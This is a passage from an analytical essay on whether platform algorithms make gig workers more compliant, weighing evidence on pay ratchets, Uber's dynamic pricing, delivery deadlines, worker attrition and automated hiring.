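Full-time drivers might still differ from part-timers in ways the records don't show. To account for this, Chen and colleagues used changes in rainfall and air quality in drivers' home towns, which could push people off farms and into full-time driving in the city without affecting what the app sends them. The resulting gap was more than three times as large as in the ordinary comparison. This is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

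The reward costs the company little. At some hours Platform X has more drivers than it needs. By giving the trips at those hours to people who also work at midday, when drivers are scarce, it can fill the midday hours without raising midday pay by as much. Chen and colleagues used a model to estimate what would happen if the company instead assigned orders at random among nearby drivers. Fares would rise by 7.79% on average, and the share of drivers on high-performing schedules would fall by about ten percentage points. Drivers who switched to flexible schedules would be 3.81% better off, counting both their pay and the value of their time elsewhere, or 3.51% better off if fares stayed fixed. Those who kept their long schedules would lose a little, and so would passengers and the company.

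On this estimate, about one driver in ten was working a schedule they would drop if the reward went away. These drivers adapted to the reward, and complying was fairly burdensome for them. That isn't evidence that they are pliable, since a driver who gives up free afternoons for steadier work may be making a good trade. The study doesn't show what happens to people who accept every trip, because the score counted hours, not acceptance. Drivers on Platform X also found it very difficult to cancel an order, so they had less room to be choosy than Uber drivers do.

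The study of American Uber drivers by the company's chief economist and colleagues found that hourly earnings fell slightly as drivers worked more hours in a week. Dubal uses this result to support drivers' complaints that hard work goes unrewarded.

Other platforms do take acceptance into account. DoorDash counts it towards the status that gives couriers priority. *Non-Exclusive Notifications for Ride-Hailing at Lyft I* (2026) describes a subtler method, in which a platform sends one request to several drivers at once and chooses them partly by the predicted probability that each will accept. Such a system would tend to pass over people who usually say no. But the prediction is specific to each driver and ride, and the paper's example of why it varies is distance. A driver who refuses long pickups might just get fewer of them, which would suit the driver as well as the platform and its riders.

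Drivers can't tell whether they are being passed over. Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, held a workshop with 15 Uber drivers in the UK. One described getting no offers after refusing two, wondered whether the system was responsible, and concluded, "I'd better accept whether it suits me or not". This fear can make drivers accept bad trips even if Uber never penalizes a refusal. It is probably the closest that the evidence on job allocation comes to showing pliability, though it depends more on drivers' beliefs than on the software.

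### Why a platform might pay willing workers less

A small example shows how the ratchet effect could arise and what it would cost willing workers.

Suppose a trip is worth $16 to the platform. Some drivers will take it for $8 or more and others only for $12 or more, and at first the platform can't tell which are which. It makes each driver one offer in each of two periods. Both sides count money in the second period at half its value, because it comes later and may not come at all. The platform can't credibly promise to ignore what it learns.

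In the second period, the platform has no reason to pay drivers more than the minimum they will accept. It offers $8 to anyone it believes is an $8 driver, and it offers $12 to anyone it believes is a $12 driver because it still makes $4 on the trip.

A driver who would work for as little as $8, and who does not look ahead, accepts $8 in the first period. The platform learns from this that $8 is enough and pays $8 again, so the driver never earns more than that minimum.

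An $8 driver who does look ahead compares two choices, where w is the first offer:

Accept now: (w − 8) + ½ × (8 − 8) = w − 8

Refuse now: 0 + ½ × (12 − 8) = 2

A driver who would work for $8 gains $2 by refusing the first offer, because the platform will assume the driver needs $12 and pay accordingly next time. The first offer must therefore be at least $10 for this driver to accept it. Drivers who need $12 still refuse $10, so the platform learns which drivers will work for less and cuts their pay from $10 to $8.

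The results depend on the mix of drivers. If 60% are $8 drivers and the second period counts at half value, the platform's average profit per driver is as follows.

| Situation | First offer | Second offer | Gain of an $8 driver | Platform's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers do not look ahead | $8 | $8 after accepting, $12 after refusing | $0 | $8.00 |
| Drivers look ahead | $10 | $8 after accepting, $12 after refusing | $2 | $6.80 |
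| Platform can promise to ignore what it learns | $8 | $8 to everyone | $0 | $7.20 |

In this model's second period, drivers who accepted earlier get $4 less for the same trip than drivers who refused. A driver who understands this will turn down $9 for a trip they would otherwise happily do for $8. If real platforms worked like this, experienced drivers might become less compliant, and the people who lost most would be newcomers and drivers who need money too soon to wait for a better offer.

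The platform also does better when drivers believe that accepting won't count against them, so a company has a reason to promise that it ignores acceptance even if it doesn't. The promise alone is therefore weak evidence. A published fare schedule like Platform X's is more convincing because drivers can check it.

Several things can stop the ratchet. If fewer than half the drivers would work for $8, the platform in this example would do better to pay everyone $12 without finding out who would take less. If every $8 driver held out, a refusal would no longer identify a $12 driver, so holding out would no longer get them a higher offer. And if a rival app paid $12 for the same trip, nobody would take $8 for long. In practice, a platform would also have to separate a driver's reservation wage from other reasons for refusing, such as traffic, tiredness or needing a toilet.

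Companies can probably make such predictions. *Learning Personalized Utility Functions for Drivers in Ride-hailing Systems Using Ensemble Hypernetworks* (2025) describes a model that predicts whether a given driver will accept a given request. In one example, according to the model, a driver refused a request largely because the driver's earlier earnings made the fare look too small. The paper suggests that such results could help companies tailor fares to different drivers. This shows that personalized pay is feasible, but not that any company uses it.

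### What happened when Uber changed its pay

If a ratchet operates in ride-hailing, then once Uber could vary pay from trip to trip, pay should have fallen most for the drivers who refuse trips least often. Two studies provide relevant evidence.

Binns and colleagues studied the UK, where drivers have a legal right to a copy of the data that companies hold about them. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers, collected the records of 258 drivers, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. In February 2023 Uber announced dynamic pricing in London, and by that summer it had extended the system across the UK. Until then, Uber had taken a fixed 25% of a fare based on time and distance. Under dynamic pricing, it set the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for each trip, using location, time, the chance of cancellation and other factors it did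 not disclose.

Adjusted for inflation, average pay before drivers' costs fell 14%, from £22.20 an hour in the year before the change to £19.06 in the year after. These figures count the time drivers spent waiting for work, as a British employment tribunal had said they should. On Uber's definition, which leaves out waiting, pay fell only 3%, from £37.01 to £35.91, so most of the loss came from longer gaps between jobs. Drivers in the workshop blamed the gaps on a flood of new recruits. If they were right, much of the loss had little to do with how Uber priced each trip.

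Uber also kept a larger share of the fare on expensive trips. Its average share stayed at 25%, but the median rose to 29%, and on some trips it took more than half. Binns and colleagues estimate that the amount Uber kept per hour of driving, before subtracting its other costs, rose by 38% between 2020–22 and 2023–24.

Binns and colleagues had continuous records for 114 drivers from a year before the change to a year after. The drivers' average pay fell from £18.52 to £17.07 an hour. Of the 114, 93 earned less after the change and 21 earned the same or more. The two groups had earned similar amounts beforehand and did not clearly differ in hours worked or years of experience. The 21 tended to accept slightly more of the trips they were offered.

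This is the opposite of what a ratchet predicts, but it is weak evidence against one. The difference in acceptance was small, and higher pay may have raised acceptance, since drivers who get good offers have less reason to refuse them. The drivers had volunteered their data to a campaigning organisation, so they may have had more trouble with Uber than most, and they were a tiny part of the roughly 100,000 Uber drivers in the UK. Binns and colleagues say they cannot isolate the effect of dynamic pricing, because passenger demand, traffic, the number of drivers and drivers' habits may all have changed at the same time.

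Some of their data fit a ratchet better. Drivers who joined after the change earned more per hour than those who had been there throughout. Newcomers have no record of accepting low offers, so a platform that learned from such records would have less basis for offering them low pay. But a company might also pay newcomers well to attract them.

American evidence suggests that drivers who accept more trips may end up being paid less. Jyotsana Kala, a PhD candidate in economics at the University of California, Irvine, studied Uber's move to algorithmic pay-setting in 2022. Kala compared drivers already on the new system with those who had not yet moved to it, which addresses some of the problems that Binns and colleagues could not avoid. According to the seminar abstract for *Algorithmic Wage Discrimination*, average earnings per trip fell, pay became more personalized, and earnings fell more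 for drivers who rejected fewer trips. Kala considers this pattern consistent with software that learns the lowest pay drivers will take from the trips they accept or reject.

The findings are preliminary, and the abstract gives no figure for how much more the willing drivers lost. It also reports that drivers waited less between trips, which may have offset some of the fall in pay per trip, and passengers seem to have benefited from lower fares. In Binns and colleagues' data, passengers paid more and drivers waited longer after dynamic pricing, so the two reforms either had different effects or took place in quite different markets.

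Kala's result has another possible explanation. Dubal writes that Uber's new American system, Upfront Fares, shows drivers the fare when it offers them a trip. The old system paid by time and distance, and drivers often could not predict how far a trip would take them. Choosy drivers can now use the fare to decide which trips to accept.

Two hypothetical drivers receive the same offers, half of which pay $6 and half $14. One accepts everything and averages $10 a trip, while the other refuses the $6 trips and averages $14. Before the reform, neither could tell which trips paid more, so both averaged $10. A researcher would find that the reform helped the driver who refuses many trips and did nothing for the one who accepts them all, although the company treated them identically. If the company also cut all its fares, the driver who accepts everything would lose the most. The choosy driver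 would earn clearly more per trip, but may not earn more per hour because of the extra waiting.

This could help to reconcile the two studies. Uber introduced upfront fares in the UK before dynamic pricing, and Worker Info Exchange International's *Has Uber’s dynamic pay cut into your livelihood?* dates their introduction to 2020. If British drivers could see the fare from then on, selective drivers already had their advantage before 2023, and a comparison of the years on either side of 2023 would miss it. Under this explanation, drivers gain by choosing their trips, and those who accept everything end up with the worst trips without anyone punishing them.

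### What drivers report and what Uber denies

Dubal's evidence comes from more than eight years of fieldwork, starting in 2014, with Uber and Lyft drivers who were organizing for better conditions, mostly in the San Francisco Bay Area. Dubal attended their meetings and protests, joined their group chats and interviewed them. Many said they had to work longer to earn what they had at first, and believed the companies offered new drivers better fares and bonuses to draw them in. One part-time driver recalled making about $200 a day at first, $150 within two months, and later struggling to reach $100.

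Drivers were especially suspicious of "quests", bonuses for completing a set number of rides in a week. Not everyone received the same offer, and drivers who had worked for more than six months repeatedly told Dubal that rides slowed down as they approached the target. A driver whom Dubal calls Domingo completed 95 of the 96 rides needed for a $100 bonus, then waited 45 minutes in a busy area for the last one. He suspected the app was passing over drivers close to a bonus because others were cheaper, but admitted there was no way to check.

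These accounts show that drivers believe effort and loyalty count against them, and that belief affects how they behave. They are weaker evidence of what the software does. Pay was falling for many drivers in these years, so someone who had accepted everything and someone who had refused half would both remember earning more. A 45-minute wait is also more memorable when $100 depends on it, and drivers who join protests are likely to have had worse experiences than those who don't.

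Uber rejects the central claim. In NHPR's *When your boss is an algorithm* (2023), a spokesperson said the company does not personalize fares to individual drivers or consider acceptance rates, total earnings or previous trips when calculating them. Lyft called Dubal's paper biased and said it relied on cherry-picked data. The same report describes two brothers who opened their Uber apps in the same room and saw nearly identical jobs, with slightly better pay for one of them. One comparison can't show why the offers differed, but results like this make Uber's denial harder for drivers to believe.

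Uber's statement covers the fare for a trip but leaves open which drivers are offered it. On an investor call in early 2024, quoted by Binns and colleagues, Uber's chief executive described targeting different trips to different drivers based on their preferences or "behavioral patterns", with the aim of offering "the right trip at the right price to the right driver". Both statements could be true if, for example, a $6 trip pays $6 whoever takes it, but Uber offers it first to drivers who usually take $6 trips. Those drivers would then earn less per trip than choosier ones, a result that critics attribute to personalized fares. Nothing in the public evidence shows that Uber does this, but its denial doesn't rule it out.

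Evidence that Uber's share has grown does not show whether drivers who accept everything earn more or less either. *Your next performance management system might work like Uber* (Sellers, 2026) reports on a study in which Len Sherman of Columbia Business School analysed 50,000 trips by three veteran drivers in Florida and Texas. In Uber's early years, the drivers kept 80 to 85 cents of each dollar that passengers paid. That fell to about 60 cents around 2019, and their pay stagnated after upfront pricing arrived in 2022, while fares kept rising. Sherman also compared 100 nearly identical trips by one of these drivers. The insurance and operating costs Uber reported for them ranged from $13.75 to $50, and tracked the passenger's price and the driver's pay, with no significant link to the trip's risk. Sellers concludes that the algorithm is "pricing workers". But one driver made all 100 trips,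 so a lasting difference between willing and choosy drivers cannot explain the variation.

Richardson (2026), in *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay*, reports that Worker Info Exchange International has sued Uber in Amsterdam on behalf of drivers in seven European countries, alleging that Uber's pay and job allocation systems make automated decisions that breach data protection law. Oxera, a consultancy the claimant commissioned, estimates that affected UK drivers have lost an average of £5,300 a year since 2021, and affected Dutch drivers €7,500 a year since 2022. Even if these estimates are right, average losses don't show whether Uber treats willing workers worse than the rest, because a platform could cut everyone's pay.

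### When speed shortens the clock

When food delivery riders in China met tight deadlines, the platforms reportedly shortened the deadlines instead of cutting pay. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* published an investigation of the two dominant platforms, Meituan and Ele.me, which penalized riders for late deliveries. It reported that the longest time allowed for a three-kilometre delivery had fallen from 60 minutes in 2016 to 45 in 2017 and 38 in 2018. Riders kept up by running red lights and riding against the traffic. Their fast deliveries became part of the data the platforms used to estimate how long a delivery should take, which left riders with still less time.

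Better routing could also have shortened the limits, so riders' speed may not explain the whole fall. But if faster riding did help shorten them, this ratchet differs from the one in the two-period example, because one rider's compliance makes the terms worse for everyone. A cautious rider who never ran a red light would still face the limit that reckless riders had helped to set, and refusing to hurry would bring penalties and no better offer later. This kind of ratchet could also sort workers by driving out people who won't take risks on the road.

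The 2020 figures are out of date. Within days of the investigation, Ele.me said it would let customers give riders an extra five or ten minutes, and Meituan said it would add eight minutes of flexibility. In July 2021 seven Chinese government bodies told platforms not to use the strictest algorithm as their standard for judging riders, and to relax delivery times where appropriate. Meituan later promised to phase out fines for lateness by the end of 2025. If a platform bases its standard on a moderate time instead of the fastest that riders can manage, one rider's hurrying does less to shorten everyone's deadline. Riders will gain less if platforms put pressure on them in other ways, such as lowering pay per order, which would also make them hurry.

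### What would settle the question

Most available records cover only completed trips, so they can't show whether choosy drivers earn more per trip because the platform offers them more or because they pick better trips. In the example of the $6 and $14 offers, completed trips average $10 for the driver who accepts everything and $14 for the driver who takes only the better offers. Records of the offers, which average $10 for both drivers, are needed to see that the company treated them alike.

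Researchers need a log of every offer, including those drivers refused or let expire. Each entry should record the driver, the time, the driver's location, the trip length, the pay and whether the driver accepted. It should also identify the other drivers who were nearby and available but did not get the offer. Researchers could then compare drivers who were in the same place at the same time but had accepted trips at different rates in the past. If those who accepted more often got lower pay for similar trips, the platform would be penalizing them through pay. If they got the same pay for each trip but a larger share of the bad trips, it would be penalizing them through allocation. If they got more offers of the same quality, it would be rewarding them.

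Even this would leave some doubt, because drivers who accept a lot may differ in other ways the company can see, such as how often they cancel. Following the same drivers over time would help. After a run of refusals, a driver should get better offers under a ratchet and fewer offers under a priority scheme. The cleanest test would be an experiment in which the platform ignored acceptance records for a random group of drivers and used them as usual for everyone else.

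Few people outside the platforms can run such tests. Binns and colleagues obtained acceptance rates through access requests, but their 258 volunteers, spread over nine years, are too few to provide many pairs of drivers on the same street at the same minute. They suggest that regulators could require more openness, and point to the trip data that New York and Chicago already release. Trip data alone would repeat the problem, however, because they leave out refused offers. Drivers who refuse low offers together would also learn from a shared log of offers whether refusing works.

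## Do workers grow more compliant the longer they stay?

People who have worked on a platform for a year may accept more offers than newcomers even if the app has not trained anyone to accept more. In the earlier example, choosy workers leave at twice the rate of eager ones. Suppose that each worker's acceptance rate also falls by 3 percentage points over the first year. The average among those still working would nonetheless rise from 75% to 76.7%, because a larger share of the choosy workers have left.

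Comparing people who have stayed for a year with newcomers is misleading because the two groups differ in how likely they were to stay, as well as in experience. In a study of an autoglass company, Shaw and Lazear found that workers' output was 53% higher after a year in the job than when they started. But those who stayed longer also produced more and learned faster in the early months, so comparing veterans with beginners would overstate how much individual workers improve.

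Two workplace studies distinguished sorting from adaptation by comparing workers with their own earlier records and tracking who left. In both, the employer used computer records of each person's work to set pay or catch misconduct, though neither involved an app that assigns jobs.

### A windshield firm and 392 restaurants

Safelite Glass Corporation, the largest installer of car windows in the United States, paid its installers by the hour until January 1994. Over the next year and a half it moved them, in stages, to a rate of about $20 for each window they installed. Anyone who would have earned less than about $11 an hour on the new rate still got roughly that amount. Lazear (1996), in *Performance Pay and Productivity*, analysed the company's records on 3,707 installers over 19 months. Most of them worked under both systems, which let Lazear estimate the effect of piece pay in two ways:

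Everyone together: log(output) = a + b × P

Each worker against their own past: log(output) = aᵢ + b × P

- Output is the number of windows a worker installs in a day.
- P is 1 in a month on piece pay and 0 in a month on hourly pay.
- a is a single starting level for the whole workforce.
- aᵢ is a separate starting level for each worker i, which absorbs anything constant about that person, such as skill or ambition.
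- b is the effect of piece pay.

Both versions also control for the month and the year. The estimate of b was 0.36 with all workers pooled and 0.20 with each worker compared with their own past. Lazear reads these as gains of 36% and 20%, so about five-ninths of the improvement came from the same people producing more. The rest came from a change in who was doing the work, though some of it may reflect which branches switched first. A rise of 0.36 in the logarithm means a 43% rise in output (e^0.36 − 1), which is probably why the journal version, Lazear (2000), puts the gain at 44%.

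Lazear predicted that piece pay would attract and keep the quickest workers, as with the fast and slow couriers earlier. The guarantee limited what slower installers could lose. After the switch, the share of installers leaving each month rose by about 0.7 percentage points, or roughly a fifth, and the most productive became less likely to leave compared with the rest. A platform could shift its workforce in the same way without punishing refusals, by rewarding willing workers as DoorDash does with its points.

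Paid sick time fell by almost 60% after the switch to piece pay, from 0.60 to 0.25 hours per worker per month. But when Lazear compared workers with their own past, piece pay made almost no difference to it. Sick leave fell because people who took a lot of it had left and the company had hired people who took little. Few installers qualified for sick pay, so the numbers are small, and low sick leave may just mean good health. Still, the drop came almost entirely from changes in who worked there, while the change in output came mainly from workers behaving differently. Sick leave is also more relevant to compliance than output is, because coming to work even when unwell is closer to compliance than fitting windows quickly.

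Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2013) found nearly the opposite in restaurants. Their paper, *Cleaning House*, studied software that detects theft by servers. In the most common fraud, a server takes payment for a drink, moves the drink on the computer to the bill of a new customer who ordered the same thing, and keeps the first customer's payment. The software, Restaurant Guard, searches for such patterns and lists the servers involved in a weekly report to the manager. Five chains installed it in 392 restaurants. The dates depended on the vendor's installation schedule, not on how much the staff stole, so restaurants still waiting for the software made a fair comparison group. The vendor also ran the software on older records, so the researchers could see thefts that no manager had known about.

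Detected theft fell by about $24 a week per restaurant, or 22%, and revenue rose by $2,975 a week, or about 7%. Pierce and colleagues think servers who could no longer steal put more effort into selling and earning tips, though the software may also have stopped a lot of theft it could not detect.

They then used the same test as Lazear. Theft fell by 5 to 6 cents per hour worked, whether they compared all the servers in a restaurant or each server with their own past, so turnover explains almost none of the fall. Some sorting did begin, as servers with a history of detected theft became more likely to leave than their colleagues. They rarely left within two weeks of a report, so most of them probably quit rather than being fired. Most managers were reluctant to fire anyone, because training replacements was expensive and they would have had to replace a large part of the staff. Servers without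 a history of detected theft got about two more hours of work a week.

Pierce and colleagues conclude that theft depends mainly on how managers run a restaurant and not on differences in people's honesty. Their data support this for the first few months. But some restaurants' records ended less than three months after installation, and sorting takes time. In the example of eager and choosy workers, departures add only 1.2 points to the average acceptance rate in the first three months, about a quarter of what they add in a year, whereas people can change their behaviour within a week. Short studies will therefore tend to find adaptation and miss sorting. Since the restaurants kept the software, the study also can't show whether the servers would have stayed honest without it.

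### Following the app less with experience

Experience may teach workers when to turn down an order, which is not misconduct. In *Learning on the Go*, Jiang and Sinchaisri (2025) analysed 1.2 million orders that 5,292 gig workers completed for a retail delivery company in New York City from November 2022 to October 2023. Ride-hailing apps usually assign trips to drivers, but these workers could browse every available order in their area and see the pay, items and locations. The app recommended some orders in a separate tab, based partly on the worker's location and past performance, but workers were free to ignore them.

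For each order that a worker accepted, Jiang and Sinchaisri worked out which others had been available in the previous hour, often dozens of them. They then estimated what made workers pick one over another:

Chance of choosing order j = exp(Vⱼ) ÷ the sum of exp(V) over all available orders

Vⱼ, the attractiveness of order j, is a weighted sum of the order's features, such as whether the worker knows the shop and whether the app recommends the order. The researchers estimate the weights from the choices people made. If the weight on recommendation is zero, workers are just as likely to pick an order outside the recommended tab as an otherwise identical one inside it.

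Workers who went on to complete at least 129 orders relied heavily on recommendations during their first 53. By the 54th order they had learned to choose for themselves, and from then on the weight they gave recommendations was indistinguishable from zero.

The people who stayed longest had followed the app most at the start. Workers who would complete 13 to 128 orders gave recommendations much less weight in their first dozen orders than those who would complete 129 or more. Those who stayed longest then followed the app less and less, so the New York workforce seems to have behaved like the one in the opening example.

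It is unclear why workers who followed the app's recommendations early on lasted longer. The recommendations may have helped beginners find orders worth taking and so given them a reason to stay. Or people who already meant to stay may have paid more attention to the app's advice. Neither explanation would mean that the company kept people for being obedient. The longest-serving workers also delivered on time more often from the start, which suggests that reliability affected who stayed.

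Veterans did accept some of the app's suggestions. The app often paired two deliveries into a bundle, which a worker had to take or leave as a whole, and about 60% of all orders came in bundles. The longest-serving workers soon got more than half of their orders this way, and this continued. Workers who completed between 13 and 128 orders more often combined separate orders themselves. Jiang and Sinchaisri explain that people can judge a bundle from its pay and route, while a recommendation depends on the app's prediction of what suits them. If that is right, veterans accepted the software's help where they could check that it was useful. But bundles may also have been most of what was on offer, so taking many of them would be weak evidence of workers' preferences.

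The study's records leave out orders that workers saw and rejected. These workers were also free to choose, so the study shows how people take advice, and its findings may not apply where workers are penalized for refusing. A ride-hailing driver who loses status by refusing trips might follow the app for much longer. But some of the drivers whom Lee and colleagues interviewed had learned to avoid bad requests without formally refusing them, so experience probably makes people more selective there too, in ways that acceptance rates don't capture.

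### Who leaves a delivery platform

Many gig workers do not stay long. Wang (2021), in *Platform Design and Operations in the Last-Mile of the Supply Chain*, followed 396 drivers who joined TForce Logistics, a parcel delivery company that uses independent contractors, between 2014 and 2019. By the end of the study, 299 had left, 254 of them within their first 50 weeks. The risk of quitting was highest in the early weeks and then fell.

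A falling risk could mean that drivers get used to the job, but it would also appear if no one changed and the people who disliked the job left first. Wang draws on the economist Boyan Jovanovic's theory that people can't know whether a job suits them until they have tried it, so poor matches end early and good ones last.

In Wang's model, each driver decides every week whether to stay or leave. The value of staying depends on pay, hours, the distance between stops, time already in the job, what the driver expects from future weeks, and a personal taste for the job that the researchers cannot observe. The model assumes two types of driver, one with a stronger taste for the job. How long drivers stay, given their pay and working conditions, indicates which type they probably are.

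About 40% of the drivers had a strong preference for the job. The other 60% stayed less than a third as long on average, although the company paid them 56% more in supplements, which it mostly used to support beginners. An extra $100 a week in ordinary pay raised retention by about 33%, compared with about 21% for the same amount in supplements. The published version, *Structural Estimation of Attrition in a Last-Mile Delivery Platform*, finds that both kinds of pay lose some of their effect as drivers gain experience, and that supplements lose it faster. *Why drivers quit* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2025), an account of the same research, reports that supplements do little to keep anyone after the 20th week.

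This is strong evidence of sorting, but it doesn't show that the company kept the more compliant drivers. "Taste" is a label for whatever makes someone stay longer than their pay and conditions would predict. They may enjoy driving, have no other offers, or be willing to put up with a lot. The records can't separate these explanations, and most drivers had few chances to refuse anything because TForce gave them one fixed route. The two types are also not very sharply defined. In Wang, Webster and Rabinovich's online appendix, the larger group makes up 52% to 71% of the drivers, depending on the assumptions.

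An economist might see the TForce results as drivers finding out whether the job suits them. A critic could reply that the drivers who stay have no alternative. To decide between these readings, researchers would need to know what each driver could have earned elsewhere, and whether those who stayed put up with things that those who left would not.

### Interviews with the people who stayed

Interviews can reveal why someone obeys, which delivery records can't, but researchers who recruit current workers will hear mainly from people who found the job bearable. Suppose that, as at TForce, 40% of recruits stay three times as long as the rest, and that the company hires at a steady pace. These long-stayers then make up two-thirds of the workers on any given day (0.4 × 3 = 1.2 parts, against 0.6 parts for everyone else).

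Bucher and colleagues studied a forum where freelancers described charging too little and keeping quiet to satisfy rules they were partly guessing at. Some people probably post on their way out, and a few may come back to complain, but most who give up on a platform are likely to stop writing about it. The comments show that anticipatory compliance exists, but not that freelancers become more compliant over time, because the bolder ones may have left and the cautious ones may always have been cautious.

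For *Expanding the Locus of Resistance*, Cameron and Rahman spent three years as workers and customers on two platforms, one for ride-hailing and one for skilled freelancers, and drew on 189 interviews. They found that workers have the most room for hidden resistance before a job starts, when customers can do little to monitor them, and less at each later stage. By the time a job ends, the customer is about to give a rating that will affect the worker's future jobs. Freelancers could rate customers too, but they said they always gave full marks so that future customers would think them easy to work with. As a result, their ratings could not warn other freelancers about bad customers.

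Cameron and Rahman study the stages of a single job rather than of a worker's time on the platform. Even if some of their interviewees had quit, the findings would show how much workers can resist at a given moment, not how they change over the years.

Research from Turkey makes the most explicit claim that workers change inwardly. *Silenced by design* (Erbil and Özbilgin, 2026), based on interviews with 41 gig workers, describes apps that leave workers no way to negotiate or appeal. Workers come to see the app's metrics as objective, blame themselves for bad figures, and obey in advance to avoid penalties. They still complain, but in encrypted chat groups, where they also share information and support one another. The self-blame matters most here, because workers who think they deserved a penalty may well take that belief to their next job.

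But couriers in Turkey also face political and economic pressure. Fewer than 14% of workers belong to a union, the state routinely suspends strikes on national security grounds, and youth unemployment passed 20% in 2023. Erbil and Özbilgin argue that the software and the political system reinforce each other, so their interviews can't show how much silence the software would produce by itself. High unemployment probably also makes unhappy couriers less likely to quit. If so, the interviews miss fewer former couriers than similar ones in New York would, and the obedience Erbil and Özbilgin found is less likely to come from defiant workers having left. That obedience could still be a sensible response to danger, one that would disappear in a safer job market.

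Warehouse workers answer to human managers as well as to software. For *Fulfillment of the Work Games*, Cheon and Erickson (2025) spent two years studying Amazon's warehouses, where handheld devices and barcodes track each person's pace. They followed workers' online communities and interviewed 16 workers, who described the "tricks" they used to deal with the tracking. Cheon and Erickson compare these tricks to what the sociologist Michael Burawoy called work games. In a factory where Burawoy worked, machine operators made a contest of beating their quotas, which made the day bearable and raised the company's output.

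On this view, a person can consent and resist at the same time. Cheon and Erickson distinguish tricks that involve active consent, passive consent, or no consent. Someone who gets better at these tricks could look more compliant every month in the company's figures while feeling more in control. But even if several of the 16 had already left Amazon, a group that small couldn't show whether people who use these tricks leave sooner or stay longer than their colleagues.

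### What remains when a reward changes

All of this evidence comes from systems that were still running, so it can't separate adaptation from lasting change. An experiment in *Designing and Sequencing Incentives for Gig Economy Workers* comes closer to doing so. Sinchaisri worked with a food delivery platform in Thailand for two months, during which the bonus scheme in each of 30 regions changed from week to week. Some schemes paid riders for hours online and others for completed orders. Some reset daily, while others required riders to meet a target on several days.

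Riders responded differently to the same bonus depending on which bonus they had the week before. Sinchaisri suggests that a bonus can build a routine that makes it easier to log on the following week, but can also raise what riders expect to earn, so that the next offer disappoints them.

Rewards therefore continue to affect how much people work for at least a week after they end. But this doesn't show that anyone becomes more willing to accept bad terms. A rider who has come to expect more should, if anything, be harder to satisfy.

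So far, time in the system seems to change workers' behaviour quickly when their employer can see it and plainly wants one thing, such as more windows or less theft. Where workers can choose whether to follow the software, as in New York, experience makes them follow it less. Sorting is strong at some firms, but mostly by skill, reliability and liking the job. Only the New York data link following the app to staying longer, and that link could have several causes. The evidence for lasting compliance comes from what workers say about themselves in interviews and forums, where people who left are hard to find.

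### A study that could separate the three

A better study would follow people from before their first job on a platform until well after their last. A platform with more applicants than places could admit people by lottery, so that those not admitted would form a similar comparison group. Before anyone started, researchers would ask about savings, other job options and the lowest pay each person would accept. They would also measure how compliant people are away from the platform. For example, an unrelated employer could offer a small paid task and then ask for extra unpaid work, which people could refuse without losing anything.

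As in the test of pay proposed earlier, the platform would then log every offer and ignore the acceptance records of a random group of workers, but this time it would tell them. The rest would earn the usual rewards for accepting. When workers quit, researchers would pay them to stay in the study, ask them why they left, and give them the outside task again. After a year, the platform would stop rewarding acceptance for a random half of the workers it had been rewarding.

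If sorting occurs, workers who are still there after a year should have accepted more offers in their first weeks than those who left, and the gap should be wider where the platform rewards acceptance. Workers who have only adapted to the rewards should accept fewer offers once the rewards end, while a lasting change should keep acceptance high. A lasting change should also make people who worked on the platform more likely than those who lost the lottery to agree to the unpaid work in the outside task.

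The comparison with people who lost the lottery should include everyone who won it, even those who quit after a month. A bad experience could make people more or less compliant before it drives them to quit, and a study of only those who stayed would miss that change.

The study would have to be large. Suppose that acceptance rates typically differ between workers by about 25 points (the standard deviation), and that researchers want a good chance (80%) of detecting a difference of 5 points between two groups. The usual formula gives the number of people they need in each group:

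2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (25 ÷ 5)² = 392

If 41% of workers are still there after a year, as in the earlier example, the platform must recruit about 950 people for every 392 who remain. The study needs one group that never has the rewards, one that keeps them and one that loses them, which makes nearly 2,900 recruits, plus the people who lost the lottery. Only 1,131 of the 5,292 workers in the New York company's records were newcomers, so the study would probably need a bigger platform or several cities. Comparing workers with their own first weeks would somewhat reduce the number of recruits needed.

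Few companies would agree to all of this, but most could do part of it, since they already record how many offers each recruit accepted in the first month and who left. If recruits who refused many offers in that month left sooner than others who worked in the same places and earned about the same, that would be the first direct sign of sorting by compliance.

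## Do automated hiring systems pick compliant people, or people who can act the part?

An employer can also get a more compliant workforce by hiring compliant people, rather than waiting for an app to change workers or drive them out. Employers now use software for much of this selection. More than 90% of US employers use algorithms to screen or rank applicants, according to research cited in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026). The positions in that paper's own data drew an average of 2,404 applications each, far more than recruiters could read.

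Whether automated hiring systems pick compliant people depends partly on what the employer trains them to predict. It also depends on the applicants, who may guess what the employer wants and act that way.

### Where a preference for compliance can enter

Call-centre applicants usually start by sending a CV or filling in a form, which software ranks against the others. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) studied PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm in the Philippines whose software scores online applications by how much detail they contain and drops those below a threshold. A detailed answer may come from a good candidate or from someone who does whatever a form asks, so willingness can count even at this stage.

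Next the applicant may take a test. Integrity tests, which employers use to predict theft and other misconduct, often include questions about attitudes to rules. Other tests mix personality questions with puzzles and imaginary work situations. A question about how to respond to a manager's bad instruction could measure judgement, honesty or obedience, depending on which answer scores points.

Applicants then have an interview, which an AI voice agent may conduct. PSG's interviewers, human or AI, ask about the applicant's commute and flexibility over shifts. Recruiters then rate the applicant's experience, English, likelihood of leaving, and salary expectations. The last two ratings favour people who are likely to stay and won't ask for more than the job pays. PSG has an ordinary business reason for this, since as many as 60% of call-centre workers may leave each year, but it still prefers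 people who accept the terms.

Some employers also use a hiring model trained on their existing staff. The vendor pymetrics, which Bommasani and colleagues studied, has applicants play online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, trust and planning. For each client, it trains a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in its database. The employer influences the result mainly by choosing those employees. If the most independent-minded staff have already quit, they can't be among the examples, so the model will tend to favour applicants who resemble the people who stayed. Earlier departures could therefore shape later recruitment without anyone intending it.

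The outcome an employer chooses to predict probably matters more than the questions it asks applicants. A model trained to find people who stay for a year and never complain would give lower scores to applicants who resemble past complainers, including workers who complained about faulty safety equipment.

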